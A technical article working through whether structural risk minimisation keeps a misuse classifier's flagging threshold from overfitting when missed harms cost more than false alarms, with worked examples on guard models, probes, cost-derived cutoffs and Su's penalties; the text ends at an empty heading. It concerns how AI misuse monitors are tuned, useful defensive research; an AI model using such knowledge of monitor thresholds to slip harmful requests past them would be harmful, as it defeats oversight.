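# Does structural risk minimisation protect a misuse classifier's flagging threshold from overfitting when missed harms and false alarms cost different amounts?

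## Misuse classifiers, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A misuse classifier is a model that scores requests to an AI system, or whole exchanges with it, for harmful use such as help with a cyberattack. If the score passes a set value, called the threshold, the classifier flags the request, and the system can then refuse it or cut the answer off. Developers add these classifiers because safety training alone does not reliably make a language model refuse harmful requests. Whoever picks the threshold usually has a modest set of labelled examples, few of them harmful, so a threshold that performs very well on those examples may do so by chance.

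Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is an old statistical remedy for this kind of luck. It subtracts a penalty from a rule's performance on the examples, and the penalty grows with the complexity of the class of rules it came from. We need some vocabulary and a little arithmetic to work out whether SRM protects a flagging threshold from overfitting when a missed harm is far worse than a false alarm.

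### From a request to a flag

One kind of misuse classifier, a guard model, is a separate language model that reads the request and answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a guard model does not output a probability directly. Software takes the raw numbers (logits) that the model assigned to the two words, rescales them to add up to one, and uses the share for "unsafe" as the score.

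An activation probe is much smaller. It reads the internal state of the model that is answering the request, which takes little extra computation because the model computes that state anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes at Google DeepMind that turn the internal state into a number between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold. They also test language models that return only a verdict and so have no threshold to set.

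Take 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and a threshold that produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The 20 harmful requests that got through are misses, so the miss rate is 20 out of 100 harmful requests, or 20%. The 999 harmless requests that were flagged are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 999 out of 99,900 harmless requests, or 1%. Prevalence, the share of all requests that are harmful, is only 0.1%, so even with a 1% false-alarm rate, just 80 of the 1,079 flags, about 7%, fall on harmful requests. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses.

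### The cost-derived cutoff

The two errors rarely cost the same. *Predicting Binary Outcomes* (Elliott and Lieli, 2010) gives the example of card fraud, where checking on a rightful cardholder wastes some effort, but failing to check when a thief has the card number is perhaps worse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) similarly argues that in high-stakes settings, missing AI misuse is worse than the inconvenience of an occasional false alarm. Neither paper quantifies the difference. For illustration, suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1 and a correct decision costs nothing.

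Now take a request with probability *p* of being harmful. Letting it through costs 100*p* on average. Flagging it costs 1 − *p*. Flagging is cheaper when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/101, a little under 1%. In general:

cost-derived cutoff = false-alarm cost ÷ (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

So at these costs it is better to flag a request even when it is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the formula for any table of costs in which a wrong decision costs more than a right one. The formula depends only on differences in cost, so the "miss cost" is how much worse it is to let a harmful request through than to flag it. Elliott and Lieli reach the same cutoff from utilities and let it vary from case to case. It should presumably vary for misuse too, since a clumsy phishing email and working malware do different amounts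 of damage. A single pair of costs is a simplification, but it is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

### Why people tune the threshold instead

A threshold of 1/101 works if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that one in a hundred requests with a score of 0.01 is harmful, but many scores are not calibrated.

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of nine guard models on twelve public data sets. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. WildGuard, the best guard for classifying requests, had an average error of 14.4%, and several models put most of their predictions above 90% confidence. Newer results are mixed. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the error ranged from 12.7% to 36.8% across language models acting as moderators. The worst of them was well calibrated on harmful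 items (3.0%) but very poorly calibrated on the benign items it wrongly flagged (73.0%). *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of only 4.3% for one guard, but also describes a reasoning guard whose scores were zero or one 99.8% of the time, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold.

Even a low calibration error may not mean that a guard's scores are reliable near a cutoff of 1/101, because the error is averaged over the whole scale and this cutoff is at the very bottom. With ten equal bins, every score below 0.1 falls into one bin, so a guard could have a low error without separating a 0.5% chance of harm from a 5% chance.

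A difference in prevalence between the training sample and real traffic causes a further problem. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a sample that is half harmful, and its scores are perfectly calibrated for that sample. In traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful, the same scores are far too high. Elkan's correction, which assumes that only prevalence has changed, divides the odds of harm by 999 in this case. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced sample, but 9 to 999 in the traffic, a probability of about 0.9%, which is just below the 1% cutoff. The right threshold on this classifier's scale is therefore about 0.91 rather than 0.01.

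*Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification* describes two ways to handle inaccurate probabilities. One is to keep the theoretical cutoff and correct the probabilities, and the other is to leave the scores alone and choose the threshold that does best on labelled data. Elkan recommends the second for classifiers that rank examples well but give them extreme probabilities. There is evidence that guard models can be like this. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence estimates were less reliable. Elliott and Lieli explain in theory why tuning the threshold can work. A good decision requires knowing only whether the probability of harm is above or below the cutoff. If a higher score always means a higher probability of harm, tuning only has to find the score at which that probability crosses 1/101.

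Tuning of this sort is routine, and scikit-learn, a standard software library, has a tool that picks a threshold from labelled data and a given set of gains and costs. But the samples can be small. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets thresholds for guardrail classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. One of its thresholds is the lowest score of any harmful record, so it misses none of those 100 but could miss harmful records outside the sample. Labelling real traffic also yields few harmful examples. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a team that labels 10,000 random requests can expect to find ten.

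### Costs per case and weights on rates

Developers often tune on rates instead of counts, minimising some weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. It is easy to confuse those weights with costs. The average cost per request is

(prevalence × miss cost) × miss rate + ((1 − prevalence) × false-alarm cost) × false-alarm rate

so the weight on each rate is the cost of one error times the frequency of the class in which it occurs. With a prevalence of one in a thousand and costs of 100 and 1, the miss rate gets a weight of 0.1 and the false-alarm rate a weight of 0.999. Each miss costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm, and still the false-alarm rate carries ten times the weight. The table of counts shows why. One more percentage point on the miss rate is a single extra miss, at a cost of 100. One more point on the false-alarm rate is 999 extra false alarms, at a cost of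 999.

A laboratory that weights false alarms more heavily than missed harms, as Kramár and colleagues do for ordinary traffic, may do so because it expects misuse to be rare, not because it thinks misuse matters less than annoying users.

In traffic with one harmful request in a thousand, weighting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equally is right only if a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm, which is the ratio of harmless to harmful requests. LMU's *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, uses this class ratio as the miss cost for unbalanced classes. The other threshold in *Beyond Red-Teaming* maximises the Youden index, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of the two rates, so it gives a miss 999 times the weight of a false alarm in this traffic, whether or not anyone intended that.

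The opposite mistake is to tune the threshold on a balanced sample, counting 100 for each miss and 1 for each false alarm. This gives the miss rate 100 times the weight of the false-alarm rate, when for this traffic it should have about a tenth. The ratio is too high by a factor of 999, so the threshold will tend to be much too low.

### Ten requests

A threshold tuned with the right cost weights can still overfit the labelled sample. Here, each miss has a utility of −100, each false alarm −1 and each correct decision 0. A rule's empirical utility is its average utility on the labelled sample, and its expected utility is its average on new requests from the same source. Overfitting is the amount by which a tuned rule's empirical utility exceeds its expected utility. Su's *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (2020) uses a scale that also rewards correct decisions but ranks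 rules in the same order. Elliott and Lieli's maximum utility estimation chooses the rule with the highest empirical utility, without any penalty.

Suppose a source sends harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers, so that no reweighting is necessary. Harmful requests have scores spread evenly between 0.40 and 1, harmless ones between 0 and 0.80. The person tuning the threshold knows none of this and has ten labelled requests. The harmful ones score 0.55, 0.63, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.95; the harmless ones score 0.08, 0.21, 0.37, 0.52 and 0.68. Three of the possible thresholds do as follows, with a flag for every score above the threshold:

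| Threshold | Misses in sample | False alarms in sample | Empirical utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 2 | −0.10 × 2 = −0.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 | −10.2 |
| 0.68 | 2 | 0 | −20.0 | −23.4 |

On the sample, a threshold of 0.52 does best, beating 0.40 by one false alarm, the harmless request that scored exactly 0.52. But a fifth of all harmful requests from this source score between 0.40 and 0.52, and the sample contains none of them. On new requests, the 0.52 threshold misses that fifth, at an average cost of 10 per request, to save about a tenth of a false alarm's cost. Such samples are not rare, since five harmful requests will all score outside that range about one time in three. Any threshold from 0.52 to just below 0.55 does equally well on these ten requests, and 0.52 is the most cautious of them.

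Overfitting does more damage when the two kinds of error carry unequal losses. If one harmful example is missing from the sample, a loss of 100 goes uncounted, while one harmless example is enough to decide the threshold.

Empirical utility is right on average for a threshold fixed in advance, but the threshold that scores best on a sample tends to be one whose utility the sample overestimates. This was once disputed. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, recount a heated discussion in Moscow in 1965, in which the professor Yakov Khurgin insisted that a probabilistic statement true of every rule must hold for the rule an algorithm picks. Chervonenkis replied that looking for the best rule is like going to a venereal clinic, where the chance of meeting someone with syphilis is much higher than at a random place in Moscow, even though the clinic is also in Moscow.

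### Structural risk minimisation

Chervonenkis and his colleague Vladimir Vapnik had by then proved a bound with a correction for the number of candidate rules. They developed SRM from that work and introduced it in their 1974 book, *Theory of Pattern Recognition*. SRM arranges the candidate rules in nested classes, from simple to complex, finds the rule in each class that performs best on the sample, and then chooses among those rules after penalising each for the complexity of its class. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes a trade-off in which a richer class fits the sample better but has a wider margin of error around that fit. He measures richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. The original theory counted all errors equally, and Su extended it to decisions with unequal costs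 by replacing the error count with empirical utility.

### A bad threshold or a bad report

Overfitting can hurt a developer in two ways. First, the chosen threshold may be worse than another available one. In the ten-request example, the chosen threshold of 0.52 has an expected utility of −10.2, when −0.25 was available. Second, the threshold's reported performance may be too optimistic, as it is here, with a utility of −0.10 on the sample but −10.2 in use. Vapnik separates the question of whether the chosen rule performs close to the best in its class from whether performance on the sample is close to true performance. He also connects them, since choosing the rule that performs best on the sample is a sound method as the data grow only if empirical performance converges to true performance across the whole class. That result concerns growing samples, so it gives little assurance with ten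 examples or a hundred.

The two errors also need different remedies. If the developer had chosen 0.40, the reported value would still have been slightly too high, at −0.20 against a true −0.25, but no other threshold would have been better. A large enough fresh labelled sample would correct the reported value for 0.52, but it would leave the threshold unchanged, and the classifier would still miss one harmful request in five.

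## Theory: how a complexity penalty guards a utility-based rule

The 0.52 threshold did best on ten requests by luck. If a developer knew how much such luck inflates the best result from each class of rules, they could subtract that amount and compare the classes by what was left. The amount depends on the unknown distribution the requests come from, so Su subtracts an estimate of the amount or an upper bound on it. Su published the method in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2021 as a remedy for overfitting in Elliott and Lieli's maximum utility estimation.

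### Which side of the cutoff

Elliott and Lieli consider a decision maker who sees features *x* of a case and must choose between two actions before learning the outcome. For a misuse classifier, the features could be a guard model's score and the length of the request, and the actions are to flag or not to flag. Flagging is the better choice when p(x), the probability that a request with those features is harmful, exceeds the cost-derived cutoff c(x).

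Only the sign of p(x) − c(x) matters, so any function that crosses the cutoff c(x) at the same points as p(x), and in the same direction, leads to the same decisions. A single threshold can represent only one crossing. If a guard gave its very highest scores to harmless news reports about attacks, p(x) could cross the cutoff a second time near the top of the scale, and a single threshold would be too simple. With one feature, a polynomial of degree *d* can change sign up to *d* times, so a cubic can represent three crossings.

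Maximum utility estimation looks for the crossings directly. From a class of functions *f*, it picks the one with the highest sample average of

b(x) × [y + 1 − 2c(x)] × sign(f(x) − c(x))

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, the sign is 1 for a flag and −1 for no flag, and b(x) is the miss cost plus the false-alarm cost. With a miss cost of 100 and a false-alarm cost of 1, b(x) is 101 and c(x) is 1/101. A harmful request then adds 200 to the total if the rule flags it and subtracts 200 if it doesn't. A harmless request subtracts 2 if the rule flags it and adds 2 if it doesn't. The difference between a catch and a miss is 400 on this scale and 100 in the ten-request example. I will divide by four to convert to the example's scale, which I will call "cost units".

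The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, as in logistic regression, which fits a probability curve to all the data without regard to costs and then applies the cutoff. A curve of the wrong shape can fit well overall but be wrong near the cutoff. Elliott and Lieli compared the two methods in simulations, reporting utility as a percentage of what someone who knew the true probabilities would get. In one simulation, where no logistic curve built from a polynomial had the right shape, the cubic maximum utility rule got 81.4% on new data with 500 examples, and the cubic logistic rule got 60.1%.

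The price is more overfitting. In another simulation, with only 75 examples, the cubic logistic curve did have the right shape:

| Rule | Utility on the sample | Utility on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic, maximum utility | 226.0% | 67.1% |
| Cubic, maximum likelihood | 139.4% | 73.1% |
| Linear, maximum utility | 146.1% | 50.3% |
| Linear, maximum likelihood | 86.2% | 37.0% |

A result above 100% on the sample is a sign of overfitting, since no rule can do better in the long run than one based on the true probabilities. The cubic maximum utility rule lost 159 percentage points between the sample and new data, while the cubic logistic rule lost 66. The linear maximum utility rule overfitted less than the cubic one but did worse on new data, because a straight line crosses the cutoff only once and the true probability crossed it three times. Someone has to choose between the classes, and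 choosing by empirical utility alone will always select the richer one.

### A cost for each example

Su shows that maximising empirical utility is the same as minimising a weighted count of errors, in which a wrong decision on an example costs

b(x) × [y(1 − 2c(x)) + 1]

With costs of 100 and 1, the weights are 200 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm. If all the weights were equal, the task would be the same as training a perceptron, an early learning machine that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Statisticians had studied overfitting in that setting for decades, and the rewriting let Su extend their results to unequal costs.

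The costs stop influencing the choice of rule under empirical utility if some rule in the class gets every example in the sample right, because that rule's weighted error count is zero whatever the weights are. Suppose the harmful requests in a sample all score above 0.7 and the harmless ones all score below 0.4. Every threshold between those values is then perfect on the sample, whether a miss costs 1 or 10,000. A developer who fears misses would want a threshold near 0.4, but empirical utility gives no reason to prefer it to 0.69. A perfect fit to the sample is more likely when the class is richer and the sample is smaller.

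### Su's procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before looking at the data, fix a series of nested classes, each containing the one before. Su's main example is polynomials of degree at most 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. In each class, find the rule with the highest empirical utility.
3. Work out a penalty for each class and subtract it from that rule's empirical utility.
4. Choose the class with the highest result, and use its rule.

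For a guard's score, the first class would allow one cut on the scale, the second two cuts and the third three. Some invented figures, in cost units:

| Class | Best empirical utility | Penalty | Penalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut | −0.60 | 0.15 | −0.75 |
| Two cuts | −0.42 | 0.24 | −0.66 |
| Three cuts | −0.38 | 0.32 | −0.70 |

Maximum utility estimation over all three would choose three cuts, but with the penalty the choice is two cuts. The penalty is the same for every rule in a class, so it can change which class is chosen but not which rule is chosen within a class.

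Besides polynomials, Vapnik builds nested classes from neural networks with increasing numbers of hidden units, and from networks whose weights must stay below a gradually rising limit. He connects the second kind with weight decay, which discourages large weights during training. A developer who trains a probe with weight decay is therefore using a method related to SRM, though the penalty probably doesn't reflect the harm caused by a miss.

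The second step can be hard to compute. Empirical utility jumps when an example's classification changes and is flat in between, so gradient-based methods don't work. Elliott and Lieli instead used simulated annealing, a form of random search. A single threshold on one score avoids this difficulty, because *n* examples allow at most *n* + 1 thresholds that classify the sample differently, and each can be checked.

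### The VC penalty

Su's first penalty uses the VC dimension:

VC penalty = 8M √(2 log ψ ÷ n) + 8M √((1 + α) log V ÷ 2n)

Here *n* is the total number of labelled requests, harmful and harmless, *V* is the VC dimension of the class, *M* is a bound on the size of any utility, and α is a positive constant that the user sets. The symbol ψ is an upper bound on the growth function, which is the largest number of ways the class can label *n* points. When *n* is larger than *V*, ψ equals (en/V)^V, where e is about 2.718. All logarithms are natural.

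The first term bounds the average overfitting in a class. It grows a little more slowly than the square root of *V*, and halving it takes somewhat more than four times as many examples. For polynomials of degree *k* in one feature, *V* is *k* + 1, so complexity grows slowly. With ten features, *V* is 11 for degree 1, 66 for degree 2 and 286 for degree 3.

*M* is where the costs come in. If a catch has a utility of 0 and a miss −100, *M* is 100. But decisions depend only on differences between utilities, so the developer can write the same preferences as +50 and −50 and bring *M* down to 50. In cost units, the first term then simplifies to

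miss cost × √(2 log ψ ÷ n)

provided that a miss is the costlier error. The false-alarm cost has dropped out. The formula treats every labelled request as if a mistake on it could cost as much as a miss, even if 999 in 1,000 are harmless. Making a miss ten times as costly makes the penalty ten times as large, with the same rules and the same sample.

The second term is an extra margin for comparing many classes, possibly infinitely many. Su notes that it can be dropped when there are only a few.

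Economists already had penalties for choosing between models, such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, but those correct a log-likelihood and shrink much faster than the VC penalty, roughly in proportion to 1/n. Su attributes the difference to the fact that the log-likelihood is a smooth function, while empirical utility jumps. Even with equal costs, the average overfitting for some sources is at least of order 1/√n, so a penalty meant to cover every source can't shrink much faster than the VC penalty.

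Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, points out that the usual VC penalty is large because it stacks one upper bound on another. To cover every source, it allows for the worst possible one. It also uses constants that are larger than necessary and often relies on an upper bound for the VC dimension, because the true value is unknown. The result is often much larger than the "ideal" penalty, which is the average of the largest gap between sample performance and true performance in the class. An oversized penalty pushes the choice towards classes that are too simple.

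### Letting the data set the penalty

Su's other four penalties estimate the ideal penalty from the sample. They all start from a ghost sample, an imaginary second sample of the same size from the same source. If a class contains a rule that does far better on the real sample than on the ghost sample, the class is flexible enough to fit noise. Because the ghost sample is imaginary, each penalty uses a substitute for it.

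**Maximal discrepancy** splits the sample into halves and finds the rule whose average utility on the first half most exceeds its average utility on the second. That difference is the penalty. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi proposed it for ordinary classification in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, and found that it can be computed by flipping the labels in one half and running the usual fitting algorithm on the altered data. With unequal costs, each example has to keep its weight when its label flips, so a harmful request that costs 100 to miss becomes a harmless one on which a false alarm costs 100.

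**Simulated maximal discrepancy** makes the result depend less on one arbitrary split. It pairs each example in one half with an example in the other, swaps the members of each pair at random, and recomputes the discrepancy. Su averages the results over many rounds of swapping.

**Rademacher complexity** gives every example a random sign instead of splitting the data into halves. Plus and minus are equally likely, and a minus reverses the example's label. The penalty is twice the average utility per example that the best rule in the class can achieve on these scrambled data, averaged over many scramblings. Koltchinskii's reasoning is that a sensible class should separate positive from negative examples when the labels are right, but not when they are random.

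To compute **bootstrap complexity**, Su draws *n* examples from the sample with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and finds the rule whose utility rises most from the original sample to the redrawn one. Su averages this gain over many draws and multiplies it by (n/(n − 1))^n, which is about 2.7 for large samples. The multiplier corrects for the redrawn sample resembling the original more closely than a ghost sample would.

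These ideas came from ordinary classification. In 1996, Lugosi and Zeger built VC penalties from the bounds of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Fromont (2007), in *Model selection by bootstrap penalization for classification*, credits Koltchinskii and, independently, Bartlett's group with proposing Rademacher penalties a few years later. She showed that these belong to a wider family of bootstrap penalties, which she introduced partly because applied statisticians preferred resampling tools they already knew. *Model selection by resampling penalization* (2009) extended the approach to other resampling schemes.

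Fromont cites early experiments by Lozano (2000) in which Rademacher penalties outperformed both standard SRM and cross-validation over a wide range of sample sizes. Those experiments covered only one artificial problem, choosing a model made of intervals, with all errors counted equally. Fromont also thinks the factor of 2 in the Rademacher penalty is too pessimistic, since the right factor seemed to be about 1 in her own experiments.

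For misuse data, these penalties have an advantage over the VC penalty but also a weakness. Suppose ten of 10,000 labelled requests are harmful and carry a weight of 200, while the rest carry a weight of 2. For any fixed rule, the total utility on scrambled data has a variance of 10 × 200² + 9,990 × 2², and the ten harmful requests account for 91% of it. The Rademacher penalty therefore depends largely on how freely the class of rules can sort those ten. The VC penalty does not depend on how many examples carry the large weight.

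A penalty computed from the sample can reflect only the harmful requests in that sample. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains no harmful ones about 37% of the time. Every example then has a weight of 2, and the estimated part of the penalty doesn't reflect the cost of a miss. Su's full penalties also include a technical term proportional to *M*, which doesn't depend on the sample's labels, but Su leaves this term out of most of the simulations because results improved without it.

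### Why the theorem holds

Su's Theorem 1 concerns the VC penalty, and its proof has three stages.

The first stage bounds overfitting within one class. Consider the largest gap between empirical and expected utility for any rule in the class. Replacing one labelled example with another changes this gap by at most 8M/n, and a quantity that no single example can move much rarely strays far from its average. (The formal version of this is McDiarmid's inequality.) To bound the average, the proof brings in a ghost sample and random signs, much as the Rademacher penalty does. A class may contain infinitely many rules, but on *n* examples they produce only a finite number of different patterns of flags, and the growth function counts them. The largest of *N* such random averages grows only with the square root of log *N*. Together these steps show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

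overfitting ≤ 8M √(2 log ψ ÷ n) + 8M √(log(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

The first part is the main term of the VC penalty, and the second is the price of certainty.

The second stage extends this to all the classes at once. The procedure picks the class with the highest penalised utility, and that could be a class whose bound fails. The probability that at least one bound fails is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for each class (the union bound). With infinitely many classes that sum could be infinite, and the technical term in the penalty prevents this by giving richer classes a wider margin. The probabilities then add up to ζ times the probability for a single class. For polynomials in one score with α = 1, ζ is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., or about 0.64. With three classes and no technical term, ζ would be 3.

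Bartlett and colleagues had used the same argument to prove a more general result for ordinary classification, that a penalty can be based on any estimate of a rule's error that rarely falls far below the true error. The better the estimate, the better the final rule. The estimate can come from a separate test sample, although this leaves fewer labelled examples for choosing the rule.

The third stage shows that the penalty doesn't sacrifice too much utility. In any class, the rule with the highest expected utility is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the sample, so its empirical utility equals its expected utility on average. Khurgin's 1965 argument works only in this case. The rule in the class that performs best on the sample has at least as high an empirical utility, and the procedure's final choice has at least as high a penalised utility as that rule. So on average, the penalised utility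 of the final choice is no lower than the best expected utility in the class minus the penalty for the class. This holds for every class, including the one that gives the tightest bound.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee on average is

shortfall ≤ smallest value of (penalty + approximation error) + 8M √((1 + log ζ) ÷ 2n)

The shortfall is the highest possible expected utility minus the expected utility of the chosen rule, averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn. The approximation error is how far the best rule in a class falls short of the best possible rule. Richer classes have larger penalties but may have smaller approximation errors. The "smallest value" is the minimum over all the classes, so the developer gets nearly the best trade-off without knowing in advance which class offers it.

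Su also shows that a wrong decision adds more to the approximation error the further the probability of harm is from the cutoff. Letting through a request with a 2% chance of being harmful costs 2 on average, while flagging it costs 0.98, so the loss is about 1. For a request with a 90% chance, the loss is almost 90. A simple class can therefore be good enough if it goes wrong only on requests close to the cutoff.

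The guarantee with high probability concerns the sample that the developer actually has. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected utility ≥ penalised empirical utility − 8M √(log(ζ/δ) ÷ 2n)

This lets the developer report a figure that is unlikely to be too optimistic. The guarantee on average concerns how good the chosen rule is. If the classes can approximate the best rule arbitrarily closely, the chosen rule's expected utility also converges to the best possible value as the sample grows.

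Both guarantees limit how bad the result can be, but the limit may be too loose to be useful if the penalty is large compared with the utilities at stake. Neither ensures that the penalised choice will beat the unpenalised one on a given sample, or even on average.

Theorem 2 gives guarantees of the same form for the four penalties computed from data. These penalties shrink slightly faster than the VC penalty as the sample grows, but the margins around them are wider. Based on the constants in Su's bounds, getting the same margin takes 9 times as many examples with maximal discrepancy as with the VC penalty. It takes 25 times as many with the two penalties that use random signs and 49 times as many with the bootstrap, provided there are at least as many rounds of simulation as examples. Su's simulations used ten rounds, which would raise the random-sign factor from 25 to 529 with 1,000 examples.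 So if these penalties work well in practice, the theorem explains only a small part of why.

### What has to be true

The labelled requests must be independent draws from the same source as the requests the classifier will later face. For harmful requests, that means the same kinds of attack in the same proportions, labelled to the same standard. Fifty rewordings of one jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) are not independent examples, and a sample built to be half harmful is not a random draw from traffic in which harm is rare. Elliott and Lieli's large-sample results allow examples to depend on one another over time, within limits, but Su's theorems do not.

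The theory requires the probability that a request is harmful to be the same whether or not the classifier flags it. Su's example is an investor whose trades are too small to move the price. The requirement seems reasonable for a single request, since its content and the user's purpose are settled before the classifier sees it. If a user reacts to a flag by rewording the next request, that request's features change, which is a problem for the separate assumption that the data come from a single source.

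**Correct decisions must always be preferred.** Whatever the features of the request, flagging it must be better than letting it through if it is harmful, and worse if it is harmless. The first part would fail if flagging a certain kind of harmful request achieved nothing, for example because the user could find the same answer with a web search. It would also fail if the developer preferred to let some attackers continue in order to study them.

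**Bounded utilities.** The harm from a miss must have a limit that the developer can state, because that limit, *M*, appears in the VC penalty and in every guarantee. Costs may differ between requests, but only if the developer can calculate them from features visible when the classifier makes its decision. If the data include requests about both phishing emails and pathogens, the cost of missing a pathogen request determines *M* for all of them.

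The first step of the procedure requires the developer to fix the classes without looking at the labelled sample, and this condition is easy to break. If the guard model was trained on the same examples used to tune its threshold, the real class of candidate rules includes every guard that the training could have produced. The VC dimension of that class may be very large, and a penalty calculated for one threshold on one score would then be far too small.

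## Theory: what the penalty does to a single threshold

If a developer doesn't change a guard model's scores, the only number left to choose is the threshold. All thresholds on the same score belong to one class of rules, so Su's penalty can't affect which one is selected.

### One class, one penalty

A threshold above every score in a sample of *n* labelled requests flags nothing. As the threshold falls, it flags one more request each time it passes a score, until it flags all of them. Thresholds can therefore label the sample in at most *n* + 1 ways, and this maximum is the growth function of the class. The VC dimension is 1, because a threshold can flag or pass any single request, but it can't flag the lower-scoring of two requests while passing the higher-scoring one.

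The proof takes one line. Call Su's penalty for this class *C*, and compare any two thresholds, *s* and *t*, after subtracting it:

(empirical utility of *t* − *C*) − (empirical utility of *s* − *C*) = empirical utility of *t* − empirical utility of *s*

The penalty *C* is a single number for the whole class, so it cancels when thresholds in that class are compared, whatever missed harms and false alarms cost. This follows from Su's definitions but is not one of Su's theorems. It holds for all five penalties, including those computed from the data.

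In the ten-request example, the VC penalty for the class of all thresholds is about 69 cost units. It lowers the value of the 0.52 threshold from −0.10 to −69.35 and that of the 0.40 threshold from −0.20 to −69.45, so 0.52 still ranks first. The penalty makes the reported value more cautious, but far too cautious to be useful. The true value is −10.2, and even a rule that got every request from this source wrong would lose only 50.5 on average.

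### Giving the penalty a choice

SRM can affect the threshold only if the developer sorts the possible thresholds into nested classes before looking at the labels. One natural hierarchy starts with the cost-derived cutoff alone, then adds eight other values to make a grid of nine, then allows every threshold. The developer could extend the hierarchy by sorting requests into ten categories of harm and giving each category its own threshold.

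The table shows the growth-function part of Su's VC penalty, 8*M*√(2 log(ways to label the sample) ÷ *n*), for *n* = 200 labelled requests. *M* bounds the size of any utility and is 50 if a miss costs 100.

| Class | Ways to label the sample | Penalty | In cost units, if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-derived cutoff only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine grid values | 9 | 1.19M | 14.8 |
| All thresholds | 201 | 1.84M | 23.0 |
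| Ten categories with 20 requests each | 21¹⁰ | 4.41M | 55.2 |

If both errors cost the same, the penalty for all thresholds is equivalent to 23 percentage points of error.

The developer has to count the labellings directly. Su's usual shortcut replaces the growth function with a bound based on the VC dimension, which is 1 for both the nine grid values and the full set of thresholds. Both would therefore get a penalty of 2.01M, and the choice between them would depend only on empirical utility, which always favours the larger class.

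With the penalties in the table, SRM replaces the cost-derived cutoff with a grid value only if the grid value lowers the average cost per request on the sample by more than 14.8. Suppose 100 of the 200 requests are harmful. Each miss adds 0.5 to the average cost, so the grid value has to avoid at least 30 of the cutoff's misses. If the cutoff misses 29 of the 100 harmful requests and a grid value misses none, with no more false alarms, SRM still keeps the cutoff.

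In the ten-request example, SRM's tendency to keep the cost-derived cutoff helps the developer. All ten requests score above 1/101, so the cutoff flags them all and has an empirical utility of −0.50. The penalties for the grid and for all thresholds are 66 and 69, so SRM picks the cutoff instead of tuning. The cutoff's expected utility is −0.49, far better than the tuned threshold's −10.2 and close to the best available, −0.25. If the developer had left the cutoff out of the hierarchy and started with the class of all thresholds, SRM would have returned 0.52.

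Whether it is safe to leave the threshold untuned depends on the classifier's scores. For the classifier trained on a half-harmful sample, where the right threshold was about 0.91, a threshold of 0.01 would flag almost everything, which is a nuisance for users but lets little harm through. The same threshold is more dangerous with a guard that scores a fifth of harmful requests below 0.01, because it would miss all of those requests and a sample of 200 would be too small to change the threshold.

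There is evidence that a little tuning can improve a detector a lot. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors that learn only from safe data and flag whatever looks unusual. They tested one of them on six language models, with harmless inputs that included two kinds of text absent from its training data. Depending on the model, a random harmful input scored higher than a random harmless one only 26.5% to 75.0% of the time. They then used 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data to rescale the scores separately within each cluster of similar inputs, and the figure rose to 96.2% to 98.6%. These figures measure ranking rather than cost, and the test data came from the same sources as the calibration data. Still, rescaling each cluster separately is closer to the ten-category row of the table than to a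 single threshold, and a worst-case penalty would count heavily against it in a small sample.

### Penalties that differ between thresholds

The developer could also build a finer hierarchy by adding thresholds one at a time. With 200 requests and a miss cost of 100, the penalty is 0 for the first threshold, 8.3 once there are two, 10.5 once there are three, and it keeps rising as more are added. If the developer starts with the lowest threshold and works up, the penalty favours low thresholds and so guards against misses, but it favours high thresholds if the developer starts at the top. Su's guarantee is equally valid in both cases, so any protection against misses comes from the developer's choice of order and not from complexity.

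*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives a more general version called the Occam's razor bound. Each rule gets a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. For losses between 0 and 1, a rule's penalty is

√(log(1 ÷ (weight × δ)) ÷ 2n)

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Suppose the cost-derived cutoff gets a weight of 1/2 and the eight other grid values get 1/16 each. With 200 requests, a miss cost of 100 and 95% confidence, the penalty is 9.6 cost units for the cutoff and 12.0 for each of the others. Another grid value now has to beat the cutoff by only 2.4 per request, not 14.8. The developer must set the weights before seeing the sample, because the proof fails if they depend on it.

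### A penalty from eight requests

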